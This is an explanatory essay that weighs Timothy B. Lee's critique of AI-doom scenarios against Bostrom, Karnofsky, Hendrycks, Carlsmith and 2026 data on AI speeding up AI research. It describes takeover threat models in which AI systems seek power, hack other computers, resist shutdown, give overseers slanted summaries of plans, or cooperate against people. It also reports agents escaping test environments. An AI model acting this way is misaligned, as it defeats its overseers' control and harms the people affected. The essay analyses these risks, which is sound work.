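# Timothy B. Lee's argument that predictions of AI doom resemble Hollywood film plots

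## What does Lee's post argue, and whose predictions is it about?

In August 2024, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee published the essay *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* in his newsletter, Understanding AI. It is about predictions of AI takeover, in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive control over the world. Here, "AI-risk writers" means people who write that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Lee calls them "doomers". Many of them write scenarios, which are concrete narratives of how events could unfold. Lee thinks these narratives simplify the future the way films simplify the past.

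According to *About Timothy B. Lee*, Lee wrote for the Washington Post, Vox.com and Ars Technica before he started the newsletter Understanding AI, and he has a master's degree in computer science from Princeton. He launched the newsletter in 2023, according to the podcast Urgent Futures, and the newsletter's front page now lists over 390,000 subscribers.

Lee wrote the essay in the summer of 2024, though people often date it to 2023. He quotes from Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, a language model released in July 2024, and says the paper was published "last month". He also looks back over the decade since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The date matters because several of his arguments rest on what AI systems could do at the time.

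### Bletchley Park and *The Imitation Game*

Lee opens with *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. At the film's climax, Turing realises in a bar that German messages often contain the same stock phrases, such as "weather report". Codebreakers who can guess part of a message can use it to work out how the sender scrambled the rest, a method called a known-plaintext attack. Turing races back to the hut that houses his codebreaking machine, the bombe, and breaks the code in less than three minutes.

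This annoyed Lee for two reasons. Cryptographers of the period already understood known-plaintext attacks, and Turing's real contributions were more sophisticated and harder to film. Turing and his colleagues spent months refining their techniques and gradually cut the time decryption took. The film also gives Turing a team of about six, who design, build and run the machine on their own. Lee later visited the museum at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and learned that thousands of people had worked there. Hundreds of people in several factories built the bombes, and by the end of the war hundreds of women were operating dozens of them.

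The film shortens the timeline and reduces the number of people involved, and Lee finds both distortions in forecasts about AI. He objects to people who present this kind of story as a prediction, not to screenwriters, whose job is to entertain.

Lee's thesis is narrower than his title. He argues that "many doomer scenarios feel oversimplified in a movie-like way", with too few characters, too simple a plot, and the fate of the world depending on a handful of events. He does not claim that AI takeover is impossible, and he thinks it silly to dismiss the idea as science fiction, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago and it is reasonable to expect more of the same. He calls the resemblance to films "not a good sign", which is much weaker than calling it a refutation, and most of the essay consists of separate arguments about how people build and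 use AI.

Lee compares predictions of AI doom to films in three ways. Films have a moment that changes everything, such as Neo taking the red pill in *The Matrix*, and Lee thinks AI-risk writers treat the arrival of human-level AI as such a moment. He instead expects each generation of AI to make the next a little easier to build. Comic-book films give one character extraordinary powers, and Lee sees a similar character in predictions of a lone AI that outwits everybody. He instead expects companies to run many copies of their best systems for many customers. Film machines such as HAL in *2001* have personalities and ambitions of their own, and Lee thinks people wrongly expect the same of real software.

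Near the end of the essay, Lee returns to the film's Turing, who spends much of his time defending an expensive machine against sceptics who believe it will never work. Lee sees the same image of a misunderstood genius in the idea that a superhuman AI's advice would be too deep for people to judge. The real Turing had to explain the bombe to his superiors and taught his methods to other mathematicians, so Lee thinks people can reasonably expect explanations from a machine too.

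### The predictions that Lee has in mind

Lee spends most of the essay on the philosopher Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*. The title refers to AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. In the passage Lee quotes, Bostrom describes a "seed AI", a program of modest overall ability with a talent for coding and AI research. The seed AI designs a smarter version of itself, which may be able to design a still smarter one, and so on. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Bostrom thinks that if it ran for long enough, it could take the system from modest abilities to superintelligence in a short time, which he calls an intelligence explosion.

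A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI, which Lee calls artificial general intelligence, to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. The first AI to do this might be powerful enough to form a singleton, Bostrom's word for a single agent or body that controls the whole world.

Lee also names Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks. In their scenarios, people create billions of AI systems for all sorts of jobs, lose control of them, and find over time that the systems have become richer and more powerful than humans, with no single system winning. Lee doesn't give the title of any work by either writer.

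Karnofsky's closest match is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and works at the AI company Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He argues that AI systems could overpower humanity by sheer numbers, even if they were no cleverer than people. He imagines that around 2036 a company builds an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each.

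That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, which might bring their number into the billions. Karnofsky argues that humanity would be in serious trouble if they joined forces against people. He puts off the question of why they would do so, and asks his readers to assume, "for some weird reason", that developers keep building AI systems that want to.

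Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* how ordinary business decisions could lead people to lose control of AI. He imagines a chief executive with an AI assistant that at first drafts emails and suggests purchases. It does this well, so the executive gives it access to the whole inbox and then the bank accounts, and after some months without errors stops checking its work closely. The executive then gives it open-ended jobs, such as designing a new product. Companies that delegate less to AI fall behind. Eventually the executive is in charge largely in name only, and autonomous AI corporations run the economy.

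Hendrycks set out the theory two months earlier in a longer paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and more companies will copy it. Over many generations the less scrupulous designs take over, even if some developers build safe ones.

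Both writers assume agentic AI, which pursues goals by taking actions over many steps. Tool AI, by contrast, gives answers or recommendations and leaves the acting to people. Lee expects future systems to stay closer to tool AI, with some freedom over small decisions while people make the large ones.

### The reception and the strawman charge

No well-known AI-risk writer seems to have published a full-length reply to the essay. The most relevant objections are general arguments about AI risk, most of which were not written in response to Lee.

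The essay got 21 votes on the discussion site Tildes. The most popular comment came from a reader who had expected a lazy dismissal but found the essay more nuanced. The reader still thought Lee did not fully deal with people misusing AI or with instrumental convergence. This is the idea that agents with very different aims will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as getting money or staying switched on, because these are useful for almost any aim. Another poster thought that corporations and governments using AI to silence dissent was a far more likely danger than a machine takeover.

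Below the essay, one reader wrote that Lee had identified what drove them away from the style of thinking on LessWrong, a forum where many AI-risk writers publish. Another thanked Lee for engaging with the ideas but complained that the piece "largely argues with strawmen of AI risk arguments". This reader argued that recursive self-improvement becomes a dominant force only once machines have taken over the last few steps that still need people, and that AI that acts without human approval will outcompete AI that waits for it.

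Lee raises the point about competition himself, so it does not show that he attacked a strawman. He credits it to a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen and answers that people can leave tactical choices to a machine and still keep the strategic ones. The critic has a better case on self-improvement. Lee writes that the process "has already started", since Meta used Llama models to filter and generate training data for their successors. But Bostrom expects explosive growth only after what he calls the crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than everybody else combined, and Meta used Llama well before any such point. Lee does, however, disagree directly with Bostrom about the speed of takeoff when he denies that there will be a clear moment of handover.

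Lee's portrait of Bostrom is recognisable, but it leaves a lot out. He treats a rise to superintelligence in "minutes, hours, or days" as Bostrom's scenario, but the book describes this fast takeoff as one of three cases. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely and that a slow one cannot be excluded, as the researcher Katja Grace noted in *Superintelligence 6*, part of a 2014 online reading group on the book. Even in the passage Lee quotes, Bostrom qualifies his claim with "under some conditions" and "might".

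Lee makes a similar omission about the lone AI. Bostrom thinks the number of winners depends on the speed of the takeoff: two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, while several probably would go through a slow one together. He devotes a chapter to worlds with several competing superintelligent powers, where he worries about cheap digital workers driving down wages and compares people to the horses that tractors and cars replaced. He also doubts that such a world would last. A singleton doesn't have to be a machine villain either, since Bostrom also counts a world democracy as one.

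Even so, the position Lee attacks is a real one. Bostrom expects a takeoff, if one comes, to be explosive, and he thinks one project could win outright even if the takeoff is only moderately fast. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

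A fairer complaint is that Lee's account of Bostrom doesn't mention that people who took AI risk seriously were already debating this position ten years before his essay, and had made some of the same objections. Grace called the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the most controversial arguments in Bostrom's book, and did not think it held. The following week, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed rapidly.

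Lee acknowledges, by citing Karnofsky and Hendrycks, that not everyone expects a fast takeoff, and he gets the outline of their scenarios right. Hendrycks explicitly rejects the idea of a single, nearly omnipotent AI that escapes from a laboratory and suddenly controls the world. But Lee's short summary treats two different mechanisms as one. In Hendrycks's scenario, companies gradually hand over power because it is profitable. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that mostly behave well until they see a chance to win by force, after which people could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained".

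Lee also says that stories of AI doom "purport to be predictions about what will actually happen". Hendrycks and Karnofsky have grounds to object to this. Hendrycks introduces the scenario in his paper as fictional and "far from certain", and makes his argument about natural selection separately. Karnofsky describes his account of how AI systems might avoid shutdown as a set of speculative examples.

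Lee's argument fits Hendrycks least well when it explains why people believe these scenarios. Lee suspects that they intuitively expect advanced AI to have "human characteristics like greed and ambition". Hendrycks explicitly rules this out. By selfishness he means behaviour that helps a system to spread, often at the expense of others, and he writes that it "doesn't require malice or even sentience". One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat it.

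Lee's argument is stronger when applied to Karnofsky, who likens the AI systems he describes to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet, and to rebels waiting for the right moment. Karnofsky also introduces the danger by asking readers to think of the *Terminator* series "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". But he leaves why AI systems might turn hostile to later essays, so these comparisons alone do not show that he expects them to have human ambitions.

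## Will AI advance in one sudden leap that leaves a single system ahead?

Bostrom's singleton scenario depends on one AI system suddenly pulling far ahead of the others. Lee thinks a sudden rise is unlikely given how companies build AI, and that their way of selling it makes a single winner unlikely too.

### Lee's case against a decisive moment

In his 2024 essay for Understanding AI, Lee counted more than 30 places in Meta's Llama 3.1 paper where the company used Llama models to prepare training data for their successors. For example, engineers described the quality they wanted and had Llama 2 judge whether web documents met the description.

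Meta's human workforce grew over the same period. The Llama 2 paper credits about 170 people. The Llama 3.1 paper lists 220 core contributors and 312 other contributors, and thanks another 204 people, for a total of 736. In 2014 Bostrom imagined a program that designs a better version of itself, but Lee points out that nobody designs a modern language model in this sense. Companies gather training data, develop the structure of the network and build huge computing clusters. Lee expects this to take a large staff and months of work even with "a ton of help from AI". People would move to the jobs that AI can't do, such as building data centres or persuading experts to supply specialised data.

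Lee wrote that in a few years, coding agents might write "80, 90, or 95 percent" of the code for the next generation of models. He doubted there would be a clear moment of handover to AI. Even if there were, he thought productivity would not necessarily jump, because AI would already be doing most of the work.

The credits show that Meta needed more people in 2024 than before, but not how long it will keep needing them, which is what the main reply to Lee is about.

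### The last human bottlenecks

The reader who accused Lee of attacking strawmen thinks everything depends on the last few steps that still need people. A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows why these steps might matter so much. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does that share *s* times faster. People do the rest at the old speed. Then:

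speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI works 100 times faster than people, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up of the whole job | Share of the remaining time that goes on human work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 99% |
| 90% | 9 times | 92% |
| 99% | 50 times | 50% |
| 100% | 100 times | 0% |

Once AI does 90 percent of the work, the tenth that people still do takes up nearly all the remaining time. Automating that tenth too would make the job about eleven times faster than it was at 90 percent. This is a problem for Lee's remark about productivity, because on these numbers the largest gains come after AI has taken over most of the work.

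The numbers are only an illustration. The formula leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which doesn't grow just because they work faster. It also leaves out the time needed to check the AI's work, and the possibility that improvements may get harder to find. Nor does it specify how long the speed-up will take. If companies need ten years to automate the last tenth, the speed-up will arrive over ten years, much as Lee expects.

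In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses the same arithmetic to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and one-tenth can't, he points out, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. He expects generating energy, mining materials and building factories to be among the parts that are hard to speed up. He and Lee's critic agree that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process, but they disagree about whether AI will eventually remove every slow step.

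Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware about every two years, but only by using far more labour and money, as their research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks AI researchers will run into the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it.

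This matters for Bostrom's model of takeoff, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the effort each further improvement takes). If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential but may be quite slow. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with the history of computing, where he takes capacity to have doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, and that doubling the hardware did not double the intelligence.

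That is a good reply to a claim about growth over many orders of magnitude. But Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may matter little for research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge, and a takeover might not require research that goes any further. Karnofsky's scenario, for instance, requires only a very large number of AI workers about as capable as people.

### What AI has done for AI research so far

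Lee's prediction about code came true in about two years. By 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing over 90 percent of the company's code, The Decoder reported.

Engineers did not necessarily get ten times as much done. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, had guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive with AI writing 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Writing code is also only part of the job. If it took up a third of researchers' time and AI wrote 90 percent of it a hundred times faster, the formula above would give an overall speed-up of only about 1.4 times.

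The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026, with access to internal data and the test scores of unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

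The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. She reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. In a simple model that gives these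 equal weight and holds the computing power for experiments fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner.

Others would convert the figures differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) estimates that a doubling requires a labour speed-up of about five times, while Anthropic's reasoning implied a figure closer to forty.

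A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the small share of research that Claude leads, which was 26 percent according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Under the formula, a 26 percent share gives a speed-up of about 1.35, while a tenfold speed-up needs a share of about 91 percent. Claude may make up the difference by helping with work that people lead, and METR found that most of the speed-up came from such help. Alternatively, Cotra's estimate may be too high.

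The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sided with Lee when commenting on Anthropic's chart in September 2026. He argued that AI already wrote nearly all the code at software companies, yet they still needed people, and the benefits for users remained unclear. Anthropic said none of the work had reached its highest level of automation. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that somebody can specify, while people keep the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise.

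OpenAI's figures fit this picture fairly well. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, reports that the company's agents put in 3.1 working days for every day of human labour, but that high-level planning was a minimal share of their work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows how uneven the agents' abilities are. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

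Forecasters have tended to expect more than this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared companies' internal records with projections from benchmark scores. The projected length of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. The gap was also widening, since OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

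Agents have also struggled with open-ended research, where nobody has broken the work into tasks for them. Narayanan notes that his own group found limits in the creativity and judgement of agents doing such research, though he thinks AI could overcome these limits in the near future.

So people are still a bottleneck, and Lee was right that AI could write most of the code without taking over the research. He was probably wrong to expect each generation to make the next only "a little bit easier" to create. If METR is right, the pace of progress at one leading company doubled within about a year, while people still did essential parts of the work. Some well-informed people had expected much less. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

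Lee's claim that there would be no clear-cut moment has held up well. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold of dramatic acceleration when AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In early November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already met it.

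This is not very reassuring, because a company could pass a dangerous point without anyone noticing. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. That would be far slower than the "minutes, hours, or days" that Lee ridicules, but it would fit Bostrom's moderate takeoff and leave people little time to react.

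### One AI or many

Lee also argues that if there are any superintelligent systems, there will be many. Chess software easily beats the best human players, but a player with a strong engine of her own is much more evenly matched against it. Similarly, Lee thinks people could ask their own AI assistants how to defend themselves against a rogue one.

Lee expects companies to run many copies of each new AI model for many customers because that is the most valuable use of their computers. Sixty men can't dig a hole in one second, even if one man can dig it in 60. Similarly, the world has far more computing power than a single model can use efficiently. Lee thinks running many copies should limit how much power any one copy can gain.

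The hole example shows why a company would run many copies, but not why it would let other people control them. An AI company can also use thousands of copies for its own research. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users can.

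Copies of one model also share its flaws, so if a fault in training gave the model a tendency to act against people, every customer's assistant would have that tendency. The chess player would do much worse if her engine chose moves that helped her opponent. Copies might also cooperate, as they do in Karnofsky's scenario, but this assumes they share goals.

Lee made a stronger version of the argument in 2025, in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI. He asked whether the best AI would become "dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI". He expected the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within a few months. He also pointed out that developers can retrain copies of a model to behave differently, so people should be able to create some that would help them, though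 he admitted that future models might not work the same way. A rival company's model or a retrained copy is less likely than an identical copy to share the rogue system's flaws.

The chess comparison, however, is hard to reconcile with Lee's expectation elsewhere that people will keep the strategic decisions for themselves. He advises the human player to run a copy of the engine "and do what it recommends", which gives her about an even chance because she stops making her own decisions. If people can defend themselves against one AI only by obeying another, they have already handed over much of the control that Hendrycks worries about losing.

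The faster the takeoff, the more a few months' lead matters. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. If both progress at twice the old pace, the leader is ahead by what used to be six months' progress. At ten times the old pace, the lead is two and a half years' progress. Lee accepts that a large enough head start could matter. He says he might find it plausible that an AI could outwit all humans if it could really "crack the secrets of DNA" in a week. His confidence in the second-best AI therefore depends on his view that progress will be gradual.

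Public models are a poor guide to how far ahead the leading company is, because they leave out the unreleased models that companies use internally. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that 2026 brought a single step up and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration at Anthropic is visible only when its unreleased models are included.

Companies may also restrict their strongest models. OpenAI reported that in August 2026 it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and confined the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, Astra-class models received 59 percent less computing power for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success. Most of the freed computing power went to other models.

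OpenAI did this for security, not to gain an advantage. But a company that can confine a model this way can also keep it from customers, which weakens Lee's assumption that everyone will have an assistant nearly as good as the best AI. In an emergency, the second-best AI might be available only to its developer.

Many AI-risk writers already expect several powerful systems. In the 2025 review *More Was Possible*, Collier writes that most AI-safety researchers are much less convinced than Lee's opponents that a single AI will rapidly become far more capable and defeat humanity. These researchers still think AI systems could take over as they become more capable, autonomous and deeply embedded in economies and armies. The second-best AI would protect people from such a takeover only if it sided with them.

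## Would AI systems have goals of their own, and could they gain power in the physical world?

The takeovers that Karnofsky and Hendrycks describe require AI systems that pursue goals people never intended and some way for those systems to gain power, but not a sudden leap or a single winner. Lee doubts that AI systems would have such goals or could gain such power. He makes his argument about goals in the 2024 essay and his argument about physical power in essays from 2023 and 2025.

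### Goals without greed

In Understanding AI, Lee draws his evidence from the AI systems of 2024. Waymo's self-driving software couldn't plan for the long term because its state reset after every ride. ChatGPT had something of a personality but started afresh with each conversation. Nobody worried that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, would develop goals of its own and outcompete people.

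Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests that such systems are harmless for a different reason, which is that they lack what he calls strategic awareness. He counts AlphaGo and, as far as he understands them, some self-driving cars as planners, since they use a model of the world to choose actions that lead to a particular outcome. A strategically aware system can also work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it uses that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board, so its plans can't include resisting a shutdown.

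If Carlsmith is right, the resets matter less than Lee supposes. A system can count as a planner in Carlsmith's sense even if it plans only while carrying out a task somebody has given it. OpenAI's agents already complete some research tasks that would take a person several hours, and extra computing power could be useful in a task of that length. Carlsmith also points out that training a system on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its situation.

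Lee suspects that people who fear AI are imagining that it would have human greed and ambition, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume either. He describes an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This does limited harm. The AI becomes much more dangerous if it hacks into other computers to calculate how to get electricity to the town it supplies, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid. Both actions would help it supply that town, whether or not it had anything like a desire for power.

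OpenAI saw a rudimentary version of this when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, so the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. OpenAI hadn't rewarded either team for controlling objects, but it also hadn't tried to discourage this, whereas the developers of a commercial system presumably would.

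One objection is that many intelligent people have little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI with much greater abilities than people might find many kinds of power that easy to get.

Carlsmith doesn't treat any of this as certain. He thinks training might teach AI systems not to consider such plans, and he names this step as one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent.

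Lee argues that a chatbot for scientists would have no reason to form goals beyond those its user sets. But AI-risk writers mostly worry about goals that nobody chose. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarizes the standard argument that nobody knows how to give a powerful AI a specific goal, and that training will generally produce goals other than the intended ones.

Lee has since accepted something close to this. In September 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Understanding AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book that engineers grow AI systems without understanding them, and so can't make them reliably follow instructions or put human values first. Lee thinks this argument is correct. If it is, he can't rely on AI systems having only the goals people give them, and his case depends mostly on what people let them do.

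### Tactics and strategy

Lee accepts that AI systems need some freedom to act. When a parked vehicle blocks the lane, Waymo's software sometimes crosses a double yellow line to get round it. But Waymo doesn't let the software decide which customers to pick up or how much to charge them. Lee expects a similar division in science. An AI might help design experiments and write code for the robots that carry them out, while a scientist decides which experiments to run. If the AI suggested hacking into somebody else's data centre to finish sooner, Lee sees no reason anyone would give it the power to do so.

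Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this division would not last. Part of his argument is economic and applies Amdahl's law to human approval: a trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can never become more than twice as fast. Branwen also points to chess played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from its suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now help mainly by preparing openings.

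Branwen also expects agentic AI to be more intelligent than tool AI. A system that can learn which actions to take can also learn which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. Where acting doesn't help, an agent can answer the question as a tool would. He concludes that people who use agents will beat people who use tools. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

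Lee replies that Branwen confuses tactics with strategy. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination without approving every turn of the steering wheel. This answers the trading example well, because a firm can set limits in advance and let the program trade within them. It works less well when the means matter as much as the goal. Suppose a chief executive tells an AI to double sales. The AI might improve the product, but it might also mislead customers or lobby the government. To keep control of the strategy, she has to notice which of the AI's many seemingly small decisions have large consequences, and a competitor who checks less will move faster.

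Carlsmith expects efficiency to favour fuller automation, but he notes that drug companies compete fiercely without racing to abandon safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market forces. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025), Lee proposed that organisations supervise AI agents much as they supervise employees, by giving each one only the access it needs and reviewing its work before using it. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh consider human oversight in scientific settings like the one Lee imagines, and argue that AI agents need more than a human in the loop.

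Restricting an agent's access also works only if the agent can't get round the restrictions. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. Lee had assumed that an AI could hack a data centre only if somebody gave it the power to. These incidents suggest that developers also have to stop agents from taking that power themselves.

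People who make the final decision also need to understand what they are approving. Lee expects even a superhuman AI to explain its advice in ordinary language, as Turing explained the bombe. He thinks people will insist on this because they want to decide for themselves how to weigh cost, safety and moral concerns in important decisions.

But Turing's superiors didn't have to rely on his explanation alone, because they could see whether the machine helped to decrypt messages. A ten-year economic plan is harder to test. Branwen cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that an AI's summary of a plan might leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present the plan in the most attractive light. The reader who accused Lee of attacking strawmen doubted that people could check such explanations at all, but expected companies and countries to follow their AI's advice anyway, for fear of losing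 to rivals who did.

### Light bulbs and nanotechnology

The 2024 essay says little about how an AI would gain power in the physical world. Lee had dealt with that in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in November 2023, where he argued that chess had misled people. The chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3545, against 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. By the standard formula for chess ratings, Carlsen could expect to score less than 2 percent of the points in a long match. But chess has simple rules and both players can see the whole board, so a program can look dozens of moves ahead. Generals and inventors can't plan that far ahead because they don't know enough about their situation.

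Lee's main example is Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials to find a good light-bulb filament. Edison called genius one percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration, and Lee thinks AI would mostly speed up the inspiration. Someone would still have to build things and see whether they worked.

One reader objected that hidden information isn't a great obstacle for computers. The program AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft better than almost all people, even though players can't see everything their opponents are doing. This is a fair reply to Lee's point about seeing the whole board, but it doesn't address Edison's problem. Nobody can repeat a war or a new kind of factory over and over, as a computer can easily do with a video game.

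Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that secretly builds vast numbers of tiny robots and spreads them around the globe to start producing nerve gas or mosquito-like weapons at a set time. Lee wasn't sure that such machines were physically possible. Even if they were, he expected that building them would take years of trial and error and equipment as complex as the machines that make advanced computer chips.

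Lee put this to Bostrom in an October 2023 interview. Bostrom agreed that it was a challenge but suggested that a smarter designer would need fewer experiments. Of the many possible molecular structures, some work only if the designer gets every measurement exactly right. A smarter designer could choose a structure that works even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them.

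Readers made similar arguments in the comments on Understanding AI. Lee had written there that a million AI systems might design a rocket very quickly, but people would still have to build and test it. A simulation always simplifies, and only a real test shows whether it has left out something important. A supplier might also give the wrong specifications for a part. One reader answered that AI could learn from past test results, and that engineers already build new skyscrapers without going through several failed prototypes first. This reader also pointed out that a rogue AI could still run some tests, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of people.

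The skyscraper example works because engineers have long experience with similar buildings, and nobody has that kind of experience with Bostrom's robots. Protein design falls somewhere in between. AI can already propose new proteins meant to bind to a chosen target, but a laboratory still has to make them and test whether they bind.

Suppose that each design had an independent one-in-ten chance of binding to its target. A laboratory that tested 20 of them would then have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. This would support Bostrom, since a good designer could make the search short. It would also support Lee, because about nine in ten designs would fail and the laboratory would have to make and test them to find out which. Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, and is much further from a machine that copies itself.

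### Who has the knowledge?

Lee's other argument in the 2023 essay draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people who work in it. Lee thinks those who expect one AI to master everything make the same mistake as the planners. Knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, and rocket companies don't publish everything they know about rockets. Armies and weapons manufacturers would be especially unwilling to share their knowledge with a rogue AI.

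A reader asked what would stop an AI from persuading people to tell it what they know. Lee answered that workers can't put some of their knowledge into words. He also thought a company would get suspicious if a stranger asked its employees oddly specific questions.

But an AI that a company uses every day reads the company's documents and helps with its work, so it may pick up much of this knowledge without asking suspicious questions. Carlsmith suggests that copies of an AI might share information much more effectively than groups of people can. Companies could prevent this by keeping their copies separate, and many would want to for commercial reasons. The dispersal of knowledge that Hayek described would then protect people only while the copies stayed separate.

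### An army with a trillion dollars

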